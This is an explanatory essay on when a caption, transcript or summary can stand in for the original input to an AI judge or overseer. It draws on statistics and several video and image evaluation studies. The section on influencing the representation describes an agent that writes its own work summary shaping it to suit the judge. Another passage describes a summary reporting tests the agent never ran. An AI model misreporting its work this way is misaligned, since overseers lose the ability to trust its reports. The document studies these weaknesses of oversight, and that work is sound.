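# When a lossy intermediate representation can be trusted as evidence for an AI overseer

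## Judges that do not see what the AI saw

Developers and researchers often use one AI system, called a judge, to grade the work of another. The judge is usually a language model that reads a question, an answer and some instructions, then returns a score or picks the better of two answers. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a system and to train new models, so a judge's mistakes can end up in the next model. Many judges never see the material the answer is about.

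A judge that can read only text may have to assess a model's answer to a question about a video the model has watched. In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, write a detailed description of each video. Text-only judges received the description, the question and the candidate answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 5. Other judges in the same experiment received frames from the video itself.

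The text-only judges did worse overall, and Waheed and colleagues conclude that video input is crucial for this kind of grading. But the gap varies across test sets when the best text-only judge on each, a choice that favors the text-only side, is compared with Qwen2.5-VL-72B judging directly from the frames. On one set, the text-only judge's rank correlation with the intended ratings was nearly equal to Qwen's, at 0.78 against 0.80. On a second, it was 0.66 against 0.76. A third set used long videos and measured how often a judge rated a correct answer above a wrong one. The text-only judge scored 0.67 and Qwen 0.71, while two small models that saw the frames scored only 0.56 and 0.57, below every text-only judge. The text-only judges were also far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so some of the gap may come from the judge rather than the description.

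So when is a verdict from the description good enough to stand in for a verdict from the video?

### Why anyone would restrict a judge

The usual reason for using a judge that does not see the original input is to save money. For *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) needed scores for 120,000 answers about videos. GPT-4V, which could look at frames, cost $30 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). ChatGPT, reading captions instead, cost $1.50 per million, and the whole scoring job cost less than $20. GPT-4V had written the captions, so the saving depended on using each caption to judge many answers. Waheed and colleagues likewise point out that the total should include the cost of writing the descriptions.

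A judge can also miss what the AI saw because the material is too long. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tests judges on video collections of about 100 hours each, which no current judge can take in at once. The judges received 128 frames, or one every 47 minutes if spaced evenly over 100 hours. A search tool that picked frames by their similarity to the question helped most judges, but the best of them still chose the better answer only 75.4% of the time. Human annotators agreed with the intended choice 93.0% of the time on a subset of the pairs. Islam and Song also examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong, and found that in about three quarters of them the judge had never been shown the deciding moment.

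Privacy concerns can keep a judge from seeing the original. A company might let an outside auditor check how its assistant handles medical conversations but share only redacted summaries of them.

Some judges cannot see what the AI saw because they accept only text. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) uses such a judge to grade video models' answers by comparing each one with a reference answer.

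Sometimes the judge is a person with little time, such as an engineer who must approve a coding agent's overnight work and reads a one-page summary instead of the log. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), two graduate students rated 200 machine-written captions by comparing them with reference captions, without access to the videos. They worked this way for scalability and for consistency with the AI judge whose scores they were validating. Their ratings correlated with that judge's at 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for picture. These correlations are decent, but the students and the AI judge read the same text. If a reference caption was wrong or incomplete, neither could tell, and the correlation could not reveal the problem.

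### Terms, and three verdicts that are easy to confuse

The *original input*, X, is everything the judged AI received or did that bears on the verdict, such as an image, a recording, a document, or the full record of an agent's actions. The *representation*, R(X), is the shorter or converted version that the judge sees. The notation follows *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026), which studies language models that label videos for social scientists, where the same problem arises. A *restricted judge*, human or AI, sees only R(X), while a *full-access judge* sees X. Both normally get the question and the final answer word for word, but they have different material to check the answer against. The judges in *PlaylistEval* are restricted by this definition, even though they look at real frames.

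Each case has three verdicts. The *correct verdict* is the one the facts support, the *full-access verdict* is the one a judge reaches with X, and the *restricted verdict* is the one a judge reaches with R(X). An overseer wants to know how far the restricted verdict is from the correct one, but researchers can usually measure only how far it is from the full-access one.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V score a sample of the same answers from video frames and compared its scores with those of the judge that read captions. The correlation was 0.47, and the two judges preferred the same answer in just over 70% of pairs, excluding ties. GPT-4V also gave higher scores, averaging 3.5 against 2.9. The comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate, because it includes no third, more reliable verdict.

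A judge with full access may not be more accurate than one that sees only a lossy version. Pipal and colleagues ran six models on the same news videos with the same instructions and varied only the input. On seven features that depend mainly on what a story is about, three models did better from extracted text (speech plus on-screen writing) and three did better from video. Supplying the original file gave no consistent advantage. If a model handles text well and video badly, it can judge more accurately from a lossy text version than from the video itself.

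The correct verdict can itself be hard to establish, because somebody has to supply it. One of the datasets in Pipal and colleagues' study has human labels for sarcasm, and the annotators' agreement in two rounds of labelling was 0.23 and 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *VideoJudge*, the "intended ratings" on two of the test sets came from a model that wrote answers of a requested quality, and a second model confirmed the ratings. In practice, "correct verdict" often means the best reference available, which is frequently a full-access verdict.

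### Two kinds of error

A single agreement rate doesn't show how many of a judge's mistakes are false positives and how many are false negatives. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the judge marks positive, and *specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative. Both measures require a definition of which cases count as positive. For a judge that grades answers, these are usually the correct answers, and for a monitor that looks for misconduct, they are the cases of misconduct.

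Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the two rates do to a reported score. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the good answers and, wrongly, a share 1 − q₀ of the bad ones, so the expected score is

$$E[\hat p] = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

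In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A system that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge overstates the accuracy of systems that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of those above that level. Anyone who knows both rates can invert the formula to recover θ, and a few hundred human-labeled cases are often enough to estimate the rates reasonably well.

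The overall score can also be roughly accurate when individual verdicts are wrong. On a check of 200 responses, the judge in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* accepted the content of five that a human had rejected and rejected two that the human had accepted. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's acceptance rate differs from the human's by only three responses in 200. The average is still usable, but it doesn't show whether the verdict on a particular response is correct.

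### What each form tends to lose

A caption contains only what its writer, human or machine, thought worth mentioning before anyone knew what the judge would need. *ViMix-14M* (2025), which presents a large set of captioned videos, tested how well a model could use captions alone to answer questions about the number of objects, their colours, prices and positions in the frame. The videos' original captions often lacked the detail for a precise answer, and longer captions written from the frames did better.

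A transcript records the words but omits the picture and most of the delivery. Islam and Song built their test around this gap by altering colours, gestures, props or positions in correct answers, which produced wrong answers that fit the transcript equally well. They discarded any set of answers that two text-only models could both put in the right order.

A summary compresses the record, and a long record may be compressed several times, as in hierarchical summarization, where a model summarizes summaries. A language model that writes a summary can also include statements that the record does not support. Descriptions and automatic transcripts can have the same problem, but a summary of a long record is the hardest to check. Invention seems worse for a judge than omission. If the question is about the colour of a car and the description does not mention it, a careful judge can at least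 notice that it is missing and decline to answer, whereas a made-up colour looks like any other evidence.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medicine has long made this sort of substitution. A trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes could count strokes, but strokes are infrequent, so the trial would need many patients and a long wait. It could instead measure blood pressure, which responds much sooner. Blood pressure is then a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that investigators use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. That outcome, such as stroke or survival, is the *true endpoint*. Weir and Taylor (2022) write in *Informed decision‐making* that surrogates make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper, and the same advantages would apply to using a judge that reads captions. In some cases, waiting for the true endpoint would also be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved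 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

Blood pressure earned this role. Many trials, of many different drugs, had measured both blood pressure and strokes and found that lowering the one reduced the other. Even that kind of record has limits. The FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* warns that some therapies improved a validated surrogate and turned out to be useless or harmful in a new setting, usually through effects that the surrogate does not measure. (The best-known disaster with a surrogate is the antiarrhythmic drug trial CAST, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised the death rate.)

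*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this framework to AI products. It treats each change to a system as a trial, the offline test score as the surrogate, and what users do once the change goes live as the true endpoint. The structure is much the same for restricted judges, but the endpoints are different. The letters follow Weir and Taylor.

| In a clinical trial | In overseeing an AI | In the video case |
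|---|---|---|
| Patient | A single judged case | One question about one video, with the model's answer |
| Treatment (Z) | A change to the AI system | A new round of training |
| Trial | A comparison of two systems | The old and new models on the same questions |
| Surrogate endpoint (S) | The restricted verdict | The score from the description |
| True endpoint (T) | The correct verdict, or the best reference for it | The score from someone who watched the video carefully |

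The analogy is imperfect because high blood pressure helps to cause strokes, whereas a restricted verdict causes nothing about the answer it grades. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat a cheap judge's score and an expensive reference label as two parallel measurements of one response, which fits this case better. Schultzberg points out that product teams have no common unit on which to compare offline scores with online metrics, because an offline score belongs to a model's output and an online metric to a user. Overseers can avoid this problem, since a restricted and a full-access verdict can both be about the same case, and anyone who obtains both can compare them directly.

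### Three questions

When one verdict triggers one action, such as blocking a transaction or reporting an agent, it matters whether the verdict holds in that single case. The medical equivalent is whether a surrogate endpoint and the true endpoint are associated across individual patients.

A judge can be unreliable on single cases and still rank two systems correctly, provided it errs at the same rates on both. With Lee and colleagues' figures, a true gap of 5 points would shrink to 3 but keep its direction. If the rates differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 65%, and B's mistakes mostly concern colours and gestures that the descriptions leave out. The judge catches 70% of A's wrong answers but only half of B's, and passes 90% of the right answers from either. A then scores 72% and B 76%, so the worse system ranks higher, and a larger test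 set would only make the wrong result look more certain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, finds that the usual correction does not reliably prevent this. If an evaluator estimates a judge's error rates once and applies them to both systems, the corrected comparison can still favour the wrong one with high apparent confidence.

Either one may fail when the judged system can influence the representation. Unlike a patient's blood pressure in a trial, an agent that writes the summary of its own work can shape that summary to suit the judge. It need not intend to, because training can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues turned their caption-based verdicts into about 17,000 training examples, each pairing an answer the judge had scored well with one it had scored badly. Training on such pairs favours answers that look right to a reader of captions.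 The resulting model gained 8.1 points on average across three existing sets of video questions, but the grader was again ChatGPT, which had not seen the videos.

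## What a representation must keep for a verdict to survive

A wrong answer can look right to a judge that reads only captions, because different videos can have the same caption. Suppose a man gives a woman a key in one video and takes it from her in another, and both captions read "a man and a woman exchange a key". The answer "he gives her the key" is right for the first video and wrong for the second, so a judge that reads only the caption cannot grade it correctly for both.

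Statisticians have a precise condition that rules this out. Let Y be the quantity the judge has to determine, usually the correct verdict. The representation R(X) is *sufficient* for Y if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid R(X))$$

If R(X) is sufficient, someone who has read it would have no reason to change the odds on any verdict after seeing X. The verdict can still be uncertain. For example, if there is a 30% chance that the answer is wrong given the original, there is the same chance given a sufficient summary.

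Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) gives two equivalent forms of sufficiency. One is that the correct verdict Y and the original X are independent once the representation R(X) is known. The other, which is easier to check in practice, is that among originals with the same representation, those with one correct verdict look just like those with another. An overseer could check this by collecting conversations with nearly identical transcripts and listening to the recordings. If the harmful ones sound systematically different from the rest, the transcript is not sufficient for judging harm.

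Whether a representation is sufficient depends on what the overseer chooses as Y. Suppose a full-access judge trusts speakers less when they have a strong accent. A transcript removes the accent, so it is insufficient for predicting that judge's verdicts, but it may still be sufficient for predicting the correct ones. A verdict that differs from the full-access verdict therefore does not always mean that relevant information was lost.

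### One transcript, two questions

Transcripts are nearly sufficient for sorting a company's recorded calls by topic, since the words usually make clear what a call is about. They are not sufficient for finding sarcastic calls, because "what a wonderful service" can be praise or a complaint. Pipal and colleagues cite similar work on parliamentary speeches, in which human coders could tell from the transcript how positive or negative a speech was, but not its level of emotional arousal.

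No lossy representation is sufficient for every question. If two originals share a representation, somebody can always ask about whatever differs between them.

Testing each channel separately is a poor way to find out which ones are needed to answer a question. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives an example in which one input is useless on its own for predicting an outcome but determines it exactly when combined with another. Sarcasm could work this way. Suppose callers use kind or harsh words in a kind or harsh tone, all four combinations are equally common, and a call is sarcastic exactly when words and tone clash. Someone with only the words or only the tone would be right half the time, while someone with both would always be right. An engineer who measured how well tone alone predicts sarcasm would find no relationship and might drop tone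 from the representation.

Sufficiency also depends on the population of cases, because the probabilities in the definition are averages over it. If tone and words always match in one company's calls, its transcripts are sufficient for telling friendly callers from hostile ones. They stop being sufficient when sarcastic callers turn up, even if the transcription software hasn't changed.

### Keeping the decision without keeping the odds

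An overseer who only has to choose an action often needs only a weaker condition than sufficiency, which is that the best action given R(X) is also a best action given X. Suppose the probability of misconduct is 95% given the full record of an agent's work and 80% given the summary, and the overseer shuts the agent down at anything above 50%. The summary is not sufficient, but it leads to the same action.

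Decision theory puts a price on failing this condition. Let u(a, Y) be the payoff from taking action a when the correct verdict is Y, written u for short. The loss from seeing only the representation is

$$L = E\big[\max_a E(u \mid X)\big] - E\big[\max_a E(u \mid R(X))\big]$$

The inner expectation, E(u | X), is the average payoff of an action given everything in the original. The maximum picks the action with the highest average, and the outer expectation averages the result over all cases. So the left-hand term is the average payoff for a judge that sees the original and always chooses the best action given what it sees. The right-hand term is the same quantity for a judge that sees only R(X). L has the same units as u, such as dollars, and is zero exactly when the weaker condition holds.

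Probabilities from a worked example in QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* show how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. Suppose half the conversations in a set are harmful. Recordings of the harmful ones sound alarming 60% of the time, ambiguous 30% and reassuring 10%, while recordings of the harmless ones sound alarming 10% of the time, ambiguous 30% and reassuring 60%. A summarizer can write only "alarming" or "reassuring", so it tosses a coin to label each ambiguous recording.

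A judge errs on 25% of conversations with either the recordings or the summaries, so L is zero if every wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1. The summaries are still not sufficient, because a summary always gives odds of three to one in one direction or the other, including when the recording is ambiguous and gives even odds.

Now suppose the penalty is 4 for missing a harmful conversation and 1 for a false alarm. The judge with the recordings flags the ambiguous conversations along with the alarming ones, for an average penalty of 0.4 per conversation. The judge with the summaries can do no better than flag everything, for an average penalty of 0.5. Changing only the penalties has raised L from 0 to 0.1. An overseer who validates a summary for one decision therefore can't assume it will be adequate for another.

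### For an ideal judge, less is never better

L cannot be negative, because a judge that has the original could produce the representation itself and decide from that alone, just as the restricted judge would. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the general rule that *garbling* a signal (passing it through a further, possibly random, step) can lower the expected payoff of the best action but never raise it.

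Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. Blackwell called a source *sufficient* for another if a statistician could reproduce the other's results from it, adding randomness where necessary but without knowing the truth. Blackwell proved that a sufficient source is at least as good as the other for every decision, however the errors are weighted. Less obviously, a source that is at least as good for every decision must be sufficient for the other. Blackwell's 1951 proof of this converse covered only questions with two possible answers, and a general proof followed soon afterwards.

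Many pairs of representations have no such ranking. Nobody can produce a transcript from silent frames or silent frames from a transcript, so each is better for some decisions and neither is better in general. Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when the verdict is yes or no, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. One summary format is at least as good as another if, at every rate of false alarms, the best possible judge misses no more positive cases with it than with the other, so a single accuracy figure can't establish the ranking.

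Information theory has a parallel result, the *data-processing inequality*. *Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y, in bits. The inequality is

$$I(R(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

with equality, QuantEcon adds, exactly when R(X) is sufficient for Y. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains what this does and doesn't exclude. Processing can make a computation tractable or reduce the effect of noise, but it cannot create information that was not in the data.

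### Why a real judge can do better with less

All of this assumes a judge that extracts everything the evidence contains, and no real judge does. *Deep Dimension Reduction for Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) points out that any reversible recoding of a sufficient representation is also sufficient. So an encrypted copy of an agent's full record is sufficient for every question that could be answered from the record, even though a judge without the key cannot use it.

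Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build a measure around this problem. They fix a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Then they compare the lowest average prediction error that any rule in 𝒱 can reach without X, written H𝒱(Y | ∅), with the lowest it can reach with X:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

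If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. If 𝒱 contains only rules for reading ordinary text, for example, decryption raises the usable information from about zero to a great deal. The inequality fails because decryption performs a computation that the observer could not. Research on this is still active, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes another measure, which quantifies what an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

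The measure can overstate how useful material is to a real judge. Xu and colleagues take the best rule in 𝒱 and require 𝒱 to include the option of ignoring the input, so extra material never counts as harmful. But a thousand pages of irrelevant log might distract a particular language model into a worse verdict than it would have reached with nothing to read.

*Utilization* is whether a judge uses the information in front of it. Sufficiency depends only on the representation and the question, but utilization also depends on the judge. Pipal and colleagues, who draw this distinction for video coding, found two models that could transcribe English speech well but almost never detected music.

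A little bookkeeping shows when restriction pays. Let D(X) be the amount by which an actual judge falls short of an ideal one when both see the original, and D(R) the same shortfall when both see the representation. Then

$$\text{payoff from } R(X) - \text{payoff from } X = D(X) - D(R) - L$$

The restricted judge does better if the representation improves its use of the evidence by more than L. That would explain why some judges do better on annotated transcripts than on audio. Such results may not last, because a better judge can reduce both shortfalls but not L. For example, a text version that works better than video today may work worse once models read video well.

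An experiment that compares one restricted judge with one full-access judge measures only the net difference between them. To find out whether the representation causes the errors, an evaluator can give it to much stronger judges and see whether they make the same mistakes. Finding two originals with the same representation but different correct verdicts, like the two videos of the key, is better still, because it proves that the representation lacks necessary information, regardless of the judge.

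### How 99.5% agreement can hide half the harm

Suppose a voice assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. In 50 of these, the words alone show the harm. In the other 50, the assistant mocks a distressed caller in words that read as kind, and only the tone shows the harm. A judge that hears the recordings gets every case right. A judge that reads transcripts gets every case right except the 50 that depend on tone.

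| Transcript judge | 100 harmful conversations | 9,900 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 50 | 0 |
| Passes | 50 | 9,900 |

The two judges agree on 9,950 of 10,000 conversations (99.5%). The transcript judge has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 50%, so it misses half of the harmful conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would agree with the full-access judge 99% of the time.

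The arithmetic is general. If a share π of cases is truly positive and the full-access judge is always right, then

$$\text{disagreement} = \pi\,(1 - \text{sensitivity}) + (1 - \pi)\,(1 - \text{specificity})$$

When π is 1%, the error rate on harmless conversations has 99 times as much weight in overall agreement as the error rate on harmful ones. Overall agreement therefore mostly measures specificity when events are rare, and an evaluator who cares about those events has to report sensitivity separately.

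Other statistics are less favorable. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. Measured in bits, the transcript verdict retains about 44% of the information about which conversations are harmful. Neither figure shows that the missed cases are all of one type, and ordinary checks could easily miss them too. Every conversation the judge flags is harmful, so a reviewer who examines only flagged conversations will find no mistakes. A random check of 200 conversations has more than a one in three chance of including none of the 50 that the judge missed.

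High agreement may not even be the right goal for the overseer. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed harmful conversation has a loss of c, and nothing in the 50 misleading transcripts distinguishes them from the harmless ones. Passing all 9,950 clean-looking transcripts gives a total loss of 50c, and flagging them all gives 9,900. An ideal transcript judge therefore passes them if c is below 198 and flags them if c is above it. With c at 1,000, it would flag all 10,000 conversations and agree with full access on 1% of them, but its total loss would be about a fifth of that of the judge with 99.5% agreement. In practice, an overseer facing those losses should get the recordings.

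### Omission, distortion and invention

The transcripts in this example fail by *omission*. What they include is accurate, but they leave out something the verdict depends on. A representation can also fail by *distortion*, which changes the relevant fact into something false, as when transcription software turns "I can't approve this" into "I can approve this". *Invention* adds something with no counterpart in the original, as when a summary of an agent's work includes a test the agent never ran.

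An ideal judge that knows how the representation was produced can treat all of these as garblings and allow for them. If a captioner always swapped "left" and "right", the caption would lose no information, because an ideal judge could swap the words back. A judge that takes the caption at face value would get every question about sides wrong. Real judges seldom know the error rates of the software that writes for them, so distortion and invention usually do more harm than the loss of information alone would.

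A judge that sees only the representation can notice an omission if the question asks about the missing detail, as with the car whose colour the description left out. But it has no such cue when the representation of an innocent case wouldn't mention that detail either. For example, a caption of a kitchen that omits a knife on the floor reads like a caption of a kitchen with no knife there.

A judge can detect distortion or invention only when it contradicts another part of the representation or something the judge knows about the world. For example, a summary must contain an error if it reports 40 passing tests in one paragraph and 35 tests in total in another. Fluent language models are good at writing consistent, plausible text even when it is false, so looking for contradictions probably catches fewer of their errors than it would of a careless human note-taker's.

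### Would the judge know that something is missing?

Someone might reply that if the judge is well calibrated, the overseer could accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to a judge with full access. A well-calibrated judge is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, for example.

Letting a model say that it lacks the information to answer works to some extent when the question makes clear what is missing. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a text-only model answer multiple-choice questions about images from captions. A caption may support the right answer, support a wrong one, or lack the information, so every question that was not yes-or-no included the option "Cannot answer from the caption". The scoring encouraged the model to use this option. On a question with four possible answers, choosing it earned 0.30 points, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from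 a blind guess. When the reader model, Qwen2.5 72B, had no caption at all, it chose that option 92.61% of the time.

That is a good result, but the task was about as easy as it gets, because the evidence was completely absent and the model had an explicit option for that case. It still picked an answer about 7% of the time. Yang and colleagues also did not offer that option for yes-or-no questions, which overseers often ask ("did the agent break the rule?").

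The voice assistant shows a problem that better calibration can't fix. Of the 9,950 transcripts that look harmless, 50 come from harmful conversations. A perfectly calibrated judge would give each of the 9,950 a 0.5% probability of harm, so it would pass them all with 99.5% confidence, including the 50 harmful ones. No confidence threshold would separate those 50 from the rest, so the overseer would have to send all 9,950 to full access or none.

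The objection is partly right. A judge can know that transcripts lack tone without knowing which conversations that affects, which helps an overseer decide which questions to give the judge. The software that writes the representation can also mark its own gaps, for instance by noting that a passage was inaudible or that it skipped 40 minutes of video, so the judge can see where to doubt. But these notes cover only the gaps the software detects, and a transcription program that was never built to register tone will not mark that tone is missing from the 50 conversations where it matters.

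## Captions and descriptions in place of images and video

To measure how much worse a judge performs with captions than with the original images, an evaluator can give it the same cases in both forms and change nothing else. Pipal and colleagues ran a broad version of this test with six models. The models labelled videos instead of grading answers, but a label such as "this clip is hateful" is also a verdict, and human coders had already supplied reference labels.

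### The same videos in nine forms

The videos came from three datasets: 603 German-language news clips from TikTok, 400 English-language videos from the video-sharing site BitChute (half of them hateful), and 650 sitcom clips (half of them sarcastic). Pipal and colleagues compared nine forms of input. One was metadata alone, such as the text and hashtags an outlet posted with its clip. Four were longer texts: an automatic transcript, the same transcript plus any on-screen writing (*extracted text*), a human transcript of the sitcom dialogue, and a description the model wrote after watching the clip. The other four included picture and sound: 16 still frames with audio, a prepared file of the first two minutes (*native video*), the untouched original, and the frames and audio with the extracted text.

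The score was macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to that category that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

On the seven news features that depend mainly on what a story is about, the models scored similarly from native video (0.70 to 0.77) but varied much more from extracted text (0.52 to 0.80). Gemma 4 12B scored 0.80 from text and 0.75 from video, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.52 from text and 0.70 from video. Testing only Gemma would have wrongly suggested that text was the better input for Qwen too.

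No form of input was best overall. Across 78 pairings of a model with a feature, extracted text came first in 16, native video in 15, the model's own description in 10 and bare metadata in 4. The choice of form alone explained only 4% of the variation in scores, but its interactions with the model, the feature or both explained another 25%. Form therefore mattered a good deal, but its effects differed between models and features and mostly cancelled out in the average.

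The best form of input for the BitChute videos depended on the question, even with the same videos and models. All six models recognized videos that target Black people best when given the extracted text, with or without frames. Five of the six recognized videos that target Jewish people best when given one of the video forms.

Giving the judge both text and video typically did not help, with a median change of −0.003 from the better single input. The errors did leave room for improvement. Depending on the model and dataset, 1–24% of decisions were right only from text and 3–47% were right only from frames and audio. Always picking the right one of the two answers would have gained a median of 0.07. For Gemma 4 12B, adding frames and audio to the text lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.75, the same as it scored from frames and audio alone.

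Pipal and colleagues also used the labels for a typical research task, regressing a news video's views on its features. With human labels, stories about conflict tended to get more views, with a coefficient of 0.79. Every combination of model and input gave a smaller coefficient, on average about a fifth of that. For 42 pairings of a model with a feature, they then checked whether the most accurate of three inputs also gave the coefficient closest to the human-coded one. It did in 17, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The two can differ because a regression depends on which videos a model mislabels as well as how many. Choosing by accuracy usually added little error, a median of 0.28 standard errors, but in the worst tenth of cases it added more than 1.2.

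The models' estimates of how common a feature was in the sample were also unreliable. Even when each model used its most accurate practical input, 45% of these estimates were off by more than 10 percentage points. An overseer estimating how often a system misbehaves would have the same problem, and would need the judge's error rates to correct the estimate.

### When twelve words were enough

One judge performed almost as well when captions replaced its images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studies *mirages*, answers that treat a blank or unrelated image as if it showed what the question asks about. For example, a model that was given an all-black image and asked where the colon was most prominent placed it in the upper right of the picture.

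The test used 12,000 responses from four versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each version answered 1,000 questions three times: with a blank image, with a wrong image from the same field, and with a wrong image from a different field. GPT-5.5 decided whether each response was a mirage, first from a caption of the image and then from the image itself. Another model wrote the captions without seeing the question. Each caption was a noun phrase of at most twelve words naming the type of image and its main subject.

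The two sets of verdicts agreed on 97.9% of responses, with a kappa of 0.951. The judge called 162 responses mirages only with the caption and 93 only with the image. If the image-based verdicts are the reference, those counts give the caption-based judge a sensitivity of about 97.5% and a specificity of about 98%. Captions also preserved the comparison between systems. The best-performing training method lowered the mirage rate by 39.3 percentage points when judged from captions and 38.8 when judged from images.

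The task suited captions unusually well. To spot a mirage, the judge mostly needs to know roughly what the picture was, and its instructions already told it when the image was blank. Many responses also stated that the image was blank or unrelated. A judge could classify those without any image, so agreement on them is weak evidence for the captions. The harder cases were wrong images from the same field, where two chest X-rays might have nearly the same twelve-word caption. These made up a third of the responses but 179 of the 255 disagreements. The judge's tendency to find extra mirages probably has a similar cause. It was supposed to excuse a response that correctly described the wrong image, but a short caption often lacks the detail needed to confirm the description.

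Agreement between two runs of one judge also doesn't show that either run is correct. When people labelled a separate sample of 420 responses, the caption-based judge's kappa with them was only 0.628. After weighting, the judge's labels gave a mirage rate of 39.0%, while the people's labels gave 24.6%. Replacing images with captions had moved the rate by 0.6 points, from 31.6% to 32.2%. At least for this judge, Ahmed and colleagues would gain far more from making it more accurate than from restoring the images. The check covered one training run of one model and included no responses to valid images.

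### What captions leave out

CaptionQA, by Yang and colleagues, measures the loss on a much wider range of questions, which a text-only model answers from captions. It has 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. Many candidate questions were answerable from general knowledge, so Yang and colleagues discarded any that a text-only model could get right more often than chance without a caption.

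GPT-5 answered close to 98% of the questions correctly from the images. Accuracy was about 9 points lower when a text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, answered from GPT-5's captions. The gap was 9 to 16 points for the three strong commercial models and 11 to 32 points for four open ones. Part of the gap may come from the change of answering model, because Qwen answered from every model's captions, whereas each model answered from the images itself.

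A model may answer questions about images well and still caption them poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 1.1 points apart when answering from images, but their captions scored 17.2 points apart. An overseer who chooses a captioner by its score on ordinary image questions could therefore choose a poor one.

Longer captions help only up to a point. Lengthening captions from about 21 words to about 317 raised scores by an average of 34 points, but lengthening them further to 471 words added less than half a point. If a caption that long still lacks a detail, the captioner probably missed it or left it out as unimportant.

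Systems that store captions for later use also lose information. AI agents that work over long periods save screenshots and notes and retrieve them when a question comes up. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) started with 245 sets of retrieved memories that had enough information to answer a given question, according to a judging model that read the dataset's own reference captions in place of the images. The study then replaced the images with new captions of three to six sentences, written without knowledge of the question. With captions from the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, 67.3% of the sets were still sufficient, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the others kept part of the information needed for the answer.

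The missing details were often small. One question was about a whiteboard on which someone had crossed out several resignation dates, which showed that the plan was still changing. GPT-4o-mini's caption left the dates out. Qwen's caption included dates but didn't mention that they were crossed out, so the plan seemed settled. In another case, Qwen described a loading spinner beside the mouse pointer as a gear icon that probably indicated settings.

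A model answering from these captions scored 48.6% and 46.9%, compared with 53.9% when it had the images. That drop is much smaller than the loss of sufficiency would suggest. The model got nearly half of the questions wrong even with the images, so it probably wasn't using some of the details that the captions left out.

Captions that experts write for other experts have the same limits. *Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 235 questions that require combining evidence from several figures in scientific papers. The models averaged 46.1% with the figures and 38.7% with only the papers' own captions. GPT-5.5, the best model with the figures, fell from 67.7% to 49.4% without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 50.2% to 25.1%. Intern-S2, the worst with the figures, rose from 26.8% to 36.6%. Replacing figures with captions may well help a judge that reads figures poorly,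 but a stronger judge has more accuracy to lose.

The captions also lost more evidence than the drop in accuracy suggests. Answers based on the figures mentioned 51.1% of the observations that experts had listed as necessary, compared with 26.5% for answers based on captions. Some of the correct answers from captions must have come from background knowledge or lucky guesses, and an overseer should not count on either in unusual cases.

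A model given even sparser text did surprisingly well at explaining jokes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, collected 1,000 social media videos that look like nonsense but make a joke or a social point, and asked models to explain the point. A text-only model that received just the speech and on-screen writing scored 4.00 out of 12. Qwen3-Omni, which had the video and sound, scored 4.98, or 5.36 when it could reason before answering. The text-only model reached 80% of the first score and 75% of the second, and it beat six of the eight video systems in the study.

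Those percentages slightly overstate how well the text-only model did. The scale subtracts points for errors and can go below zero, so the ratio of two scores does not measure relative understanding. The share of explanations that matched the human-written meaning is easier to interpret, and it was 44.1% from text, compared with 56.5% and 61.4% from video. The text-only model also lost more points for invented content than either version of Qwen3-Omni, presumably because it filled in scenes it could not see.

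### Captions written before and after the question

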